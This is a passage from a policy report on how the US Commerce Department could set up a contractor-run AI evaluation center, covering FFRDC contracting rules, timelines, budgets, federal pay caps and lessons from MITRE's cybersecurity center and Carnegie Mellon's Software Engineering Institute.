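The agency next invites organizations to compete for the contract. Under Part 35, contracting officers should start with technically qualified bidders and compare their ideas, staff, experience and facilities. Cost matters but doesn't usually decide the winner. For an AI center, the agency might have to choose between a bidder with excellent AI researchers and one with secure buildings and long experience of government work. If a company wins, it must keep the center separate from its other business.

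A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which has up to 100 days to decide. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract in the meantime. The new Part 33 is meant to reduce protests, but Bradley lists the protest statute among the remaining requirements.

The agency and the operator also need a sponsoring agreement under section 35.403 (formerly 35.017-1). It must set the center's mission and limits and specify who owns the center's capital assets if the relationship ends. For an AI center, those assets would include its computers, and Commerce would be wise to settle who keeps the private test questions as well.

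After signing the contract, the agency still has to order each piece of work. Dark Reading's *NIST Awards Contract to MITRE to Support Cybersecurity Center of Excellence* describes NIST's contract as a single-award "IDIQ" (indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity), which means that NIST agreed general terms with one operator, MITRE, and orders work as it needs it. A new AI center would need its first task orders, enough staff to carry them out, and premises where developers would trust it with an unreleased model. Security clearances would delay classified tests, but the center could begin with unclassified ones.

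### How long it has taken

The best-documented case is NIST's cybersecurity center. NIST published the first of three notices, *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center*, on 22 April 2013 and the last on 16 July. It had planned to invite proposals that fall but was still drafting the invitation in January 2014, when it met potential bidders at an event it had announced in *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Proposed Federally Funded Research and Development Center*. MITRE won the contract on 24 September 2014, more than 14 months after the last notice.

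The timelines for the Homeland Security centers are less precise. The department created its first center, the Homeland Security Institute, in April 2004, about 17 months after the law that authorized it. It announced plans for a successor on 3 April 2008 and chose MITRE to run the new center in 2009. Based on this case, FAS estimates that it takes 12 to 18 months to get from notice to full operation. That looks optimistic as a general rule, because NIST needed 17 months just to reach a contract.

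The institutes inside government moved faster. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first testing agreements within ten months of its announcement in November 2023. It and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024. UK AISI was also announced in November 2023 and published results for five models in May 2024. It had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023.

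| Organization | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute | Law authorizing it, November 2002 | Center created, April 2004 | About 17 months |
| Homeland Security's successor center | Notice, 3 April 2008 | Operator chosen, 2009 | 9 to 21 months |
| NIST's cybersecurity center | First notice, 22 April 2013 | Contract, 24 September 2014 | 17 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announcement, November 2023 | First published pre-deployment test, by October 2024 | Under 12 months |
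| UK AISI | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | First results for five models, May 2024 | About 13 months; 6 from the institute's own launch |

These figures understate the institutes' advantage in speed, because theirs include the time up to a model test, while NIST's includes only the time up to the contract. The institutes could begin with a few staff inside an existing agency and did not have to choose an operator. But they started when no government had a testing agreement with the leading developers, whereas a new center could build on CAISI's agreements if the developers consented.

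### A center announced in January 2027

Suppose Commerce publishes its notice on Monday, 4 January 2027. The 90-day rule would allow a contract from 4 April, but Commerce is very unlikely to finish the competition by then. The table shows three more realistic schedules. In the fast one, Commerce has the invitation to bidders ready before it publishes the notice, and it chooses an operator in eight months. The other two follow NIST's pace in 2013–14, one with a protest that takes the full 100 days and one without a protest. All three assume that, once the operator can start work, it needs six months to hire a first team, prepare unclassified premises and begin testing.

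| Stage | Fast schedule | NIST's pace | NIST's pace with a protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Contract | September 2027 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Operator can start work | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 |
| First unclassified tests | March 2028 | December 2028 | March 2029 |
| Model generations passed | About one | About two | About two |

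The last row counts major numbered versions. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026, which suggests about one major version a year, with several smaller releases in between. At that pace, a center that opened in December 2028 would test models roughly two generations newer than those its planners knew. Commerce could allow for this by asking bidders to show how quickly they can build new tests, and by leaving the choice of specific tests to later task orders.

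The delay is a strong argument against relying on a new center to deal with dangers expected in 2027 or 2028, though not a decisive one against creating a center intended to last for decades. FAS recommends establishing its proposed laboratory within two years, which is realistic for awarding a contract but leaves little time for a bid protest or slow hiring.

### Possible shortcuts

Under section 35.404, the agency does not need to publish a notice if a law requires it to create the center. A law that only allows the agency to create it may not be enough, and Homeland Security published a notice in 2008 even though it already had statutory authority. The waiver would save little time, since the agency can prepare the competition during the 90-day notice period. Congress could save much more time by naming the operator or letting Commerce choose one without a competition, but members of Congress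 have long complained about contracts awarded this way.

A small pilot such as TACK would be easier to staff and house than the full laboratory, but Part 35 has no simpler procedure for a small FFRDC. NIST's cybersecurity center, whose budget FAS compares to TACK's, took 17 months to reach a contract. A pilot would start much sooner as a project inside an existing organization than as its own FFRDC.

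A cooperative agreement with a nonprofit would avoid the FFRDC rules. Under such an agreement, an agency funds and takes part in work for a public purpose. (The cooperative research agreement behind DualChem is different, because it lets a federal laboratory share work with a partner but not pay the partner.) But section 35.002 requires a contract when the main purpose is to buy something for the government's direct use. Commerce could use a cooperative agreement to fund better public methods for measuring AI, but confidential reports on particular models for its own officials look more like a purchase. The nonprofit would also lack an FFRDC's special access to government data, staff and facilities.

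The most practical shortcut is a task order to an existing center, because it requires no new operator or sponsoring agreement. Commerce could start with the center it already sponsors, which MITRE runs for NIST, and ask it to test whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. That work seems close enough to the center's cybersecurity mission. To use a center that another agency sponsors, such as the Software Engineering Institute, Commerce would need the sponsor's permission and would have to follow competition rules and document that private industry couldn't do the work. The last requirement could be hard to meet because many companies and nonprofits now test models.

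Section 35.405 (formerly 35.017-3) also limits existing centers to work that fits their purpose, mission, scope or special competency. Chemistry tests or studies of deceptive AI would be hard to justify under that limit at MITRE's center. If Commerce changed the center's basic purpose to include them, it would have to repeat the steps in section 35.404, including the 90-day notice and the proof that nobody else can do the work. Commerce might still avoid a new competition for an operator, depending on how much the existing contract covers.

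## The cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST

The Commerce Department's National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which is part of MITRE, is the closest existing model for the AI center that FAS proposes, because its sponsor, NIST, also houses CAISI. It provides engineers, project managers and building services to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a NIST program in Rockville, Maryland. Federal staff manage the program, which brings companies and government engineers together to work out how to combine commercial security products.

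### Why NIST wanted an FFRDC

NIST founded the Center of Excellence in February 2012 with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County. By April 2013, 11 companies had joined as partners and pledged hardware, software and staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2013). NIST wanted an operator that could assemble specialists quickly and that competing companies would all trust.

Some commenters objected that hundreds of private firms could do the work. In its January 2014 reply, NIST agreed that the firms had the skills but argued that a business looking for future contracts would be less objective. The operator might also see the intellectual property of many rival companies. The critics thought ordinary contracting rules could deal with such conflicts, for example by requiring a firm to sell the part of its business that caused one. NIST preferred an operator that had no such conflict to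 begin with. That argument applies well to AI, since a commercial testing company may want the developers it tests as customers.

NIST also had to show that no existing center could do the job. It reviewed the 40 FFRDCs that existed then and found only one, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), with cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement. NIST ruled SEI out because its mission and staff were too narrowly focused for a program meant to get industry to adopt existing products. The test was lenient because a center can be good at something that its mission statement leaves out. If Commerce applied the same test to frontier AI, a new center would probably pass.

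### What the contract allows

When NIST awarded the contract, it announced a ceiling of $5 billion and a maximum length of 25 years, made up of a five-year base period and four five-year options. HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract DOCSB134114CQ0010*, a contract record last updated in March 2025, shows that NIST had committed about $230 million in more than ten years, or 5% of the ceiling. A large ceiling for an AI center would therefore be a poor guide to its likely budget.

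The money comes through task orders, and NIST negotiates the cost and terms of each one before work starts. Loren Data's SAM Daily (2014), a copy of the government's contract notices, lists the first three:

| Task order | Maximum cost | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Solving security problems specific to one industry ("use cases") | $6.1 million | 2 years |
| Solving problems common to many industries ("building blocks") | $5.5 million | 2 years |
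| Managing operations and planning facilities | $17.6 million | 5 years |

That is up to $5.8 million a year for technical work and $3.5 million a year for operations and facilities. The operator's duties include cleaning the building and controlling who enters it. Even a small AI center would have costs of this kind, and they would probably be higher if it had to guard unreleased models.

MITRE planned to employ 40 security specialists alongside a core group of NIST staff, according to ClearanceJobs (2014). NIST renewed the contract in October 2024, and MITRE (2024) says the renewal followed a "comprehensive review" and runs through 2029.

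### How companies take part

For each project, NIST describes the problem and invites companies to offer relevant products. Companies that join sign a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST and contribute their products and their engineers' time. Engineers from the companies, NIST and MITRE then build a working system in the Rockville laboratory and write a guide that other organizations can follow.

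The center's project on "zero trust" took more than five years to go from a draft description to a final guide. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a network checks every request for access, even from people already inside it. NIST published the draft description in March 2020 and invited companies to take part that October. The first part of the draft guide came out in June 2022, and the final version, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, came out in June 2025. It includes 19 example systems built with 24 companies, including Cisco, Google and Microsoft.

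The project took more than five years from the draft description to the final guide. That pace was tolerable because the principles of network security change slowly and readers could use the drafts in the meantime. A report on a frontier model that took as long would be out of date long before it was finished. An AI center could use this process to write guides on test methods, as long as it tested individual models much faster.

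### Spending and audits

The FFRDC spent $29.6 million on research and development in fiscal year 2025, the third-lowest total among the 41 centers, according to NCSES. NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026) shows that almost 98% of that went to experimental development, meaning work on new or improved products and processes, and none to basic research. TACK, the small version of FAS's proposed laboratory, would have a similar budget but would need to spend part of it on the basic science of measuring AI, which Commerce has no experience buying through this center.

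The center's spending appears to have risen by 26% in 2025, but the 2024 figure is doubtful. It is $23,557,000, identical to the 2020 figure in NCSES's *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, so someone may have copied the old number. The center has not grown much in any case, since it spent $33.7 million in 2021.

NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and experimental development* gives a much higher figure of $106.9 million in commitments to the center in fiscal year 2024, including $83.6 million from the Defense Department. Commitments can exceed a year's spending, but the center reported no Defense money in 2024 or 2025. That total would also be almost half of everything committed under the contract in its first decade. The Defense money probably belongs to another center, so about $25 million to $30 million a year is a safer estimate of this center's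 size.

There appears to be no published audit devoted to the FFRDC. The Department of Commerce inspector general's page on NIST, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, lists reports including reviews of pandemic aid, a manufacturing program and the agency's working capital fund. The absence of a critical audit is only weak evidence that the center performs well, particularly since it is so small.

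The inspector general has criticized NIST's management of a related program, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity ratings to records of known software flaws. Otto reports in *Federal audit reveals NIST's NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication* that a contract for this work lapsed in February 2024 and a backlog built up. The Record reported that NIST promised to process about 6,200 flaws a month, although it had never processed more than 5,000 and had no plan for reaching the target. MITRE's FFRDC was not responsible for these problems, but they are a reason to doubt that NIST could supervise a much larger AI contractor without more staff of its own.

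### New centers for AI and quantum technology

In December 2025 NIST gave MITRE two more centers to run, both for AI. One is meant to make American manufacturing more productive, and the other to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks by detecting threats as they happen and automating the response. NIST is investing $20 million in the two centers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*. That is twice CAISI's annual allocation, though the money may have to last for several years. A MITRE manager told CyberScoop that the goal was to make a major difference to both fields within three years, partly by using MITRE's existing AI laboratories.

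Neither center is on the government's list of FFRDCs. MITRE (2025) describes the arrangement as a "new agreement" that builds on its work for the cybersecurity FFRDC, but doesn't say whether the money comes through the FFRDC contract. The infrastructure center could plausibly fit that contract, but the manufacturing center would be harder to justify because factory robots have little to do with cybersecurity.

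Since August 2026 both centers have also been part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NIST joined through a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science (Bennet, 2026, *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*). The manufacturing center's first project under the program is on drones for civilian and military use, and NIST wants AI to help increase production capacity tenfold in two years. The memorandum could make it easier for NIST to work with the national laboratories, but it mainly covers quantum science, biotechnology and materials, so it does little directly for model testing.

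NIST made a similar deal in June 2026 with SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. SRI is setting up a center to help manufacture quantum components, and NIST plans to invest an initial $20 million. SRI had already led NIST's consortium for the quantum industry under a cooperative research agreement.

In both cases NIST set up a center with a nonprofit it already worked with, without creating a new FFRDC. It could do the same for AI evaluation. The infrastructure center's work is already close to this, since NIST expects the two AI centers to develop "technology evaluations" and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. These newer centers make it harder to argue that Commerce has nowhere else to put such work, although FAS is right that the cybersecurity FFRDC doesn't evaluate models in general. However, a center that isn't an FFRDC would lack an FFRDC's special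 access to data, which matters more for testing unreleased models than for building drones.

### How steady the money is

Supporters of FFRDCs value the form for its stability, but in spring 2025 MITRE announced 442 layoffs in McLean, Virginia, after the Trump administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts.

MITRE also came within a day of losing the funding for its best-known public service, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that companies and governments know they are discussing the same one. On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then extended it for 11 months. MITRE runs the catalogue through its Homeland Security FFRDC, so a long-term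 relationship with a sponsor did not prevent the funding from nearly lapsing.

Spending on research and development at the six FFRDCs that MITRE runs shows how unevenly the year went. The figures are in millions of dollars for fiscal years:

| Center | Main sponsor | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense | 1,442.6 | 1,504.1 | +4.3% |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury | 281.4 | 202.6 | −28.0% |
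| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | 255.5 | 162.4 | −36.4% |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | 248.8 | 188.3 | −24.3% |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | 186.5 | 200.9 | +7.7% |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | Commerce | 23.6 | 29.6 | +25.7% |
| **Total** | | **2,438.3** | **2,288.0** | **−6.2%** |

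NCSES doesn't explain the changes, and the declines may not all come from canceled contracts. Still, three of the six centers lost about a quarter or more of their spending in a year. MITRE as a whole lost much less because its largest center, which works for the Defense Department, grew. A new nonprofit with a single AI center and a single sponsor would have no other work to offset such a loss. This is a good reason to favor an operator that has other work, even though that work could create conflicts of interest.

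Government offices have faced cuts too. NIST has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that tests encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The White House has asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by 55% in fiscal year 2027, to about $800 million. Figures in ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* show that Congress rejected a similar request the year before. The cybersecurity FFRDC has so far done better than NIST, its sponsor, but NIST pays for its work, so a cut that large would probably affect it too.

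### What carries over to AI testing

At the cybersecurity center, companies sign their agreements with NIST, federal staff manage the program, and the contractor supplies specialists. This division of labor would suit an AI center well. CAISI could keep its agreements with developers and have a contractor run some of the tests, if the developers agreed to give the contractor access. The cybersecurity center also shows that competing companies will put their products and engineers in the same laboratory when a neutral organization runs it.

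But those companies have more to gain than an AI developer would. The center shows customers how to use security products together, and a company whose product appears in a guide gets publicity. NIST doesn't rank the products or declare any too dangerous to sell. An AI evaluation might show that a model helps people make weapons or that its safeguards are easy to defeat, and the developer might then have to delay a release. The center's success in attracting volunteers is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would keep volunteering for tests that could go badly for them.

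The technical work also differs, because the center's engineers try to make existing commercial products work together, while evaluators of a frontier model often have to invent the test first. Commerce could copy much of the cybersecurity center's contract for an AI center, but it would need to hire a different kind of staff and judge their work by different standards.

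## The Software Engineering Institute, a center founded for a new technical field

When the Defense Department created the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in 1984, people still argued about whether software development counted as engineering. AI evaluation is at a similar stage now, so SEI is a better guide than MITRE's cybersecurity center to what happens when a government funds a center before its field has settled methods.

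### The "software crisis" and the first mandate

By the early 1980s software was a common cause of delays and failures in weapons systems. *A Technical History of the SEI* (Druffel, 2017), an insider's account by the institute's director from 1986 to 1996, describes the practices behind these problems. Engineers usually designed a system's hardware before considering its software, assuming that programmers could adapt later. As a result, systems often entered service late, with computers one or two generations old. Programmers also wrote much of the code in low-level languages, some used by only one military service, and this kept them from using newer tools.

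The department had few people who could fix these problems, and its existing FFRDCs specialized in subjects such as space, radar and logistics. In 1982 a task force proposed a software institute as part of a larger research program. Resistance to a new FFRDC threatened to delay the program, so officials went ahead with the rest of it and asked a panel of industry and university leaders to review the institute proposal. The panel strongly supported it.

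The department invited bids in May 1984, received seven, and chose Carnegie Mellon University that December. The first contract was worth $100 million over five years. The selection was fast, but the institute then had a difficult start. It began with 15 staff, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and worked in an old factory while its permanent building was under construction. Robert Kent, who managed the selection for the Air Force, writes in Druffel's history that the department, universities and industry all put pressure on the institute. It replaced two directors in its first year of operation, which stalled its work, and a new AI center could lose a year in the same way.

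The institute's main job was to get better methods into common use. The task force wanted it to spend 60% of its core funding on this, 20% on direct help to defense projects, 10% on research and 10% on education. An AI center would need to spend a larger share of its funding on research at first, because it would have fewer proven methods to pass on.

### An emergency team in five weeks

On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infected about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal (2015). Experts around the country had to work together to stop it, but they communicated mainly over the network, and many sites had disconnected from it. Two program managers at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, coordinated the response. According to Communications of the ACM, they then wrote a confidential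 memo recommending a permanent team, on duty around the clock.

DARPA and SEI agreed on 14 November to base the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in Pittsburgh. CERT began work on 6 December with one SEI employee, an administrative assistant and three part-timers borrowed from the IT department. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organization could keep enough expertise in house, so CERT would coordinate outside experts.

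That was less than five weeks after the worm, which supports the case for giving urgent AI work to an existing center. But the speed also depended on the task. A few people with a hotline could start coordinating experts at once, whereas testing a frontier model takes more preparation.

CERT had no regulatory power, and its founders wanted a neutral body outside government. It gained influence by being useful to software companies. Someone who found a flaw could report it through CERT without the company learning who they were, and CERT could approach several competitors whose products shared the flaw. It normally gave a company 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, with more time for complicated repairs and less if attackers were already using it. By 2012 CERT had working relationships with more than 600 technology companies. Druffel credits it with helping to persuade companies to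 provide free security updates, which they had originally planned to charge for.

An AI center could set similar deadlines for jailbreaks. These deadlines would be harder to enforce by publicity alone, because a developer often can't remove a model's dangerous ability as cleanly as a programmer can fix a bug.

### The Capability Maturity Model

In 1986 the Air Force and MITRE asked SEI for a way to judge whether a contractor could develop software competently. SEI had just recruited Watts Humphrey, who had led similar work at IBM, where some sites delivered much more predictably than others. In 1987 the institute published a questionnaire about a firm's working practices and a five-level scale. At level 1, success depends on individual effort, while at level 5 the organization measures its work and uses the results to keep improving. A fuller version, the Capability Maturity Model, followed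 in the early 1990s and set out the practices each level requires. The model rates how an organization works and does not test the software it produces.

Firms wanted a confidential diagnosis, while the Air Force wanted to compare bidders. SEI had promised to protect what contractors told it, so the Air Force's request created what Druffel calls a "serious dilemma". SEI then developed a separate method for government buyers, who used it to choose suppliers, monitor contracts and award incentives. The two methods sometimes produced inconsistent results, and in 1995 SEI published a common standard for both. An AI center would face the same dilemma if developers told it in confidence about weaknesses and an agency then wanted that information to help choose a supplier.

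A high rating became a selling point. A Lockheed Martin executive said that her unit's level 5 rating put it ahead of many competitors, and outsourcing firms in India and China used ratings to reassure foreign customers. SEI trained outside assessors and licensed them around the world. In 2002 it published Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which combined several of its models. Organizations in 74 countries eventually reported assessments.

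SEI transferred the business in 2012 to the CMMI Institute, a subsidiary of Carnegie Mellon's commercial arm. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, bought the institute in 2016. The transfer freed SEI to work on newer problems, in keeping with its mandate. It also put a standard developed with government money under the control of an organization that earns money from its use.

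#### Did higher ratings go with better software?

Most studies found that they did, but none could show that the ratings caused the improvement. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (1994), Herbsleb and colleagues at SEI collected data from 13 organizations that were trying to improve their processes. Among those that reported productivity, the median gain was 35% a year. The median yearly fall in defects reported after release was 39%. These organizations volunteered their figures, so the sample probably favors successes.

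Clark's *Quantifying the Effects of Process Improvement on Effort* (2000) is more convincing on cost because it separated the effect of maturity from other influences across 161 projects. Moving up one maturity level reduced the effort a project needed by 4% to 11%, which is useful but far less than the SEI figures suggest.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter directly studied the quality of 30 software products from one company in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (2000). Products developed at higher maturity had fewer defects. The extra procedures took effort, but the company saved more effort by having fewer defects to repair. Good management might explain both the high maturity ratings and the better software, and results from one company may not apply to others.

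A top rating seems to be a better sign of predictable schedules than of predictable quality. Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (2007), studied 37 projects at four level 5 organizations. Their models predicted effort and development time with an average error of about 12%, but defects with an error of about 49%. Druffel also hedges about quality, writing that assessments made firms' performance more consistent and "presumably" improved their software.

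Bollinger and McGowan were early critics of using the ratings to award contracts, in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (1991). Koch reported in CIO magazine's *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004) that some outsourcing firms exaggerated their ratings or lied about them. A firm could also advertise one division's rating as if it covered the whole company. Publishing the assessment method let contractors prepare for it, which encouraged real improvements but also made it easier to impress the assessors without improving.

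The Air Force seems to have recognized the problem, as it later worked with SEI on short reviews that checked whether contractors worked at the level their proposals described. An AI center that rated developers' safety procedures would need similar checks. It should also test the models, since a developer with good paperwork can still build a dangerous model.

### The contractors' cybersecurity certification

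The Defense Department used SEI's five-level scale again in January 2020, in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program to check that contractors protect sensitive information. Until then, contractors had mostly vouched for their own compliance. SEI and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the first version, which graded both a contractor's security measures and how thoroughly they were part of its routines.

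Contractors, especially small ones, complained about the cost and complexity. In November 2021 the department reduced the five levels to three and stopped grading routines. It based the middle level on 110 security requirements that NIST had already published. The department began adding the certification to new contracts in November 2025.

The revised program kept outside assessments for many firms but dropped much of what SEI's maturity model had contributed. A research center can draft a standard quickly, but its sponsor has to make it work for thousands of companies and may change it substantially. Commerce should expect to do the same with any AI standard a center writes.

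### The attack on Tor

In 2014 SEI researchers damaged the trust that CERT had built over 25 years when they attacked Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, describes the events in *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (Princeton CITP, 2014). On 30 January, 115 new relays joined the network as part of an effort to identify people who ran or visited its hidden websites. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, discovered and removed them on 4 July.

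Meanwhile, CERT researchers had offered to present an attack of this kind at Black Hat, a security conference. When the Tor Project asked for details, they at first refused and later gave only hints. The conference canceled the talk because Carnegie Mellon and SEI had not approved the material for release.

In November 2015 the Tor Project alleged, in *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?*, that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. The university replied that it obeys lawful subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The FBI called the reports of a payment inaccurate, but Just Security, a law and policy publication, noted that the FBI did not say it had paid nothing.

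According to a court order in February 2016, SEI had found a suspect's internet address during research on Tor funded by the Defense Department, and the FBI had obtained the address with a subpoena. The suspect was accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. A search warrant in the case mentioned about 78 addresses that had visited the market's section for sellers. The judge ruled that identifying the suspect was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Motherboard, which reported the order, called the payment claim unsubstantiated. The FBI would not explain how it knew about the research.

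The subpoena is therefore the better-supported explanation, but it did not resolve the ethical objection. Felten pointed out that CERT existed to prevent attacks by passing information about flaws to the people who could fix them. Its staff had instead attacked real users for months and withheld the details. Schneier (2015), a prominent security expert, wrote in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* that CERT had lost its credibility as an "honest broker". He at first said that CERT had never told the Tor Project about the flaw, but corrected this a month later. Another critic told Motherboard that the revelations might make researchers' work harder.

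How much lasting harm CERT suffered is unclear, since nobody seems to have measured whether people reported fewer flaws to it afterward. Police can also subpoena what an AI center's testers collect. A center that studies how people misuse chatbots could end up holding conversations that investigators want. It should therefore decide before each study what personal data it needs and how soon it will delete them.

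### Size, AI work and the sponsor's influence

SEI has 600 to 700 staff and, by FAS's estimate, a budget of about $130 million a year, roughly 13 times CAISI's allocation. The Defense Department renewed its contract in 2025 for another five years without competitive bidding. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* gives the maximum value as $1.5 billion, while HigherGov's contract record (2025) lists $3.2 billion. Both figures are well above five years of spending at the current rate.

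In 2020, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* called the institute the only FFRDC focused on software-related security and engineering. The equivalent 2025 announcement, *Renewed Mission*, added artificial intelligence to that description.

Two SEI projects from 2023 apply its older work to AI. The AI Security Incident Response Team extends CERT's job to flaws and attacks involving AI systems. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which SEI set up with the Defense Department, develops ways to measure whether military operators trust an AI system as much as its performance justifies. Misplaced trust or distrust leads people to follow bad advice or ignore a system that works. Both projects are relevant to frontier models, but measuring operators' trust in a military system is a narrower task than determining whether a new model is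 safe to release.

That focus reflects who funds SEI. Oversight of the institute moved from the Air Force to the Secretary of Defense's office in 1987, to DARPA in 1988 and back to the Secretary's office in 1998, and Druffel writes that each move changed its priorities. The planned division of SEI's work did not last. Some defense programs treated the 20% set aside for direct support as free help, so the Air Force encouraged SEI to charge them for it. Demand kept growing, and paid projects came to dominate the institute's work. In 2010 the Defense Department told SEI to use its core funding mainly for research.

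An AI center at Commerce would probably face the same pressure, because agencies with an urgent question about a new model would have money to spend and little patience for basic work on measurement. Commerce could protect that work by giving it a separate budget from the start, which SEI's sponsor did only after 26 years.

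## Pay and hiring

Pay is the best argument for a contractor-run center. Federal law limits what CAISI can offer a researcher, while an FFRDC's operator sets its own salaries. FAS claims in its memo on the National AI Laboratory that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal salaries, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. That seems about right for the leading companies. But an FFRDC would have to pay far more than the national laboratories usually do to close much of the gap. UK AISI has also recruited well on salaries that CAISI could legally match.

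### The limits on federal pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and a supplement for expensive areas. The supplement can't raise anyone's salary above level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the government's personnel office (OPM), lists that level at $197,200. Because of the cap, the top three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pay table for the Dallas area, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The cap is the same in San Francisco, where CAISI has an office and competes with AI companies for staff.

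NIST has its own pay system, which groups the 15 grades into five wide bands. This gives managers more room to set a starting salary, but the top of the scale is no higher. For scientists and engineers in the Washington area, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) gives these ranges:

| NIST band | Equivalent grades | Salary in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| III | 11–12 | $85,447–$133,142 |
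| IV | 13–14 | $121,785–$187,093 |
| V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 |

Agencies can get around the cap in several narrow ways. An agency can create a senior scientific post that pays up to $228,000, or $209,600 if the personnel office hasn't certified the agency's system for appraising such staff, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). It can also ask the personnel office for "critical-position pay" for a job that needs exceptional expertise, which normally allows up to $228,000 and in exceptional cases $253,100. Anything higher requires the president's written approval. Agencies can add recruitment and retention bonuses, but for most employees salary and bonuses together can't exceed $253,100 in a year.

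NIST's most generous option comes from *Hiring critical technical experts*, a law in the U.S. Code that lets the agency hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. The limit of 15 covers all of NIST, including its work on encryption, quantum technology and manufacturing, and the authority expires in August 2027.

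The House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center hire up to 15 such experts of its own, with the same pay ceiling. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the Senate, S. 3952 would extend NIST's existing authority through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

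Fifteen people at $292,000 each would make a big difference to an office of CAISI's size, but their salaries alone would cost $4.4 million a year, out of a budget of $10 million. Even at the ordinary cap, the whole budget would pay only about 50 salaries, with nothing left for benefits, offices or computing. If Congress abolished the pay cap and did nothing else, CAISI therefore couldn't hire many more people than it does now.

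The committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He has suggested that CAISI needs about $100 million. The House draft of the Great American AI Act comes close to that figure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts above the usual limits.

### How long federal hiring takes

Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates when it has a severe shortage or a critical need. This speeds up hiring but doesn't raise pay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, an FFRDC or a qualifying nonprofit, but not a company, can also lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The lender can keep paying the person's normal salary while the agency reimburses the lender, so CAISI could use a highly paid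 professor without putting that person on the federal pay scale.

NIST can also hire temporary experts by the day. NIST's *2026 expert and consultant daily wages* (2026) lists standard rates of up to $629.84 a day, and managers can justify a higher rate to match what someone earns in the private sector. That could be enough to hire a biologist for a few weeks to review test questions. NIST's recruitment page for CAISI, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, also mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits.

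The largest recent experiment in federal technical hiring is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. The launch followed cuts that pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Most recruits were to earn about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management wanted 1,000 recruits by the end of March 2026.

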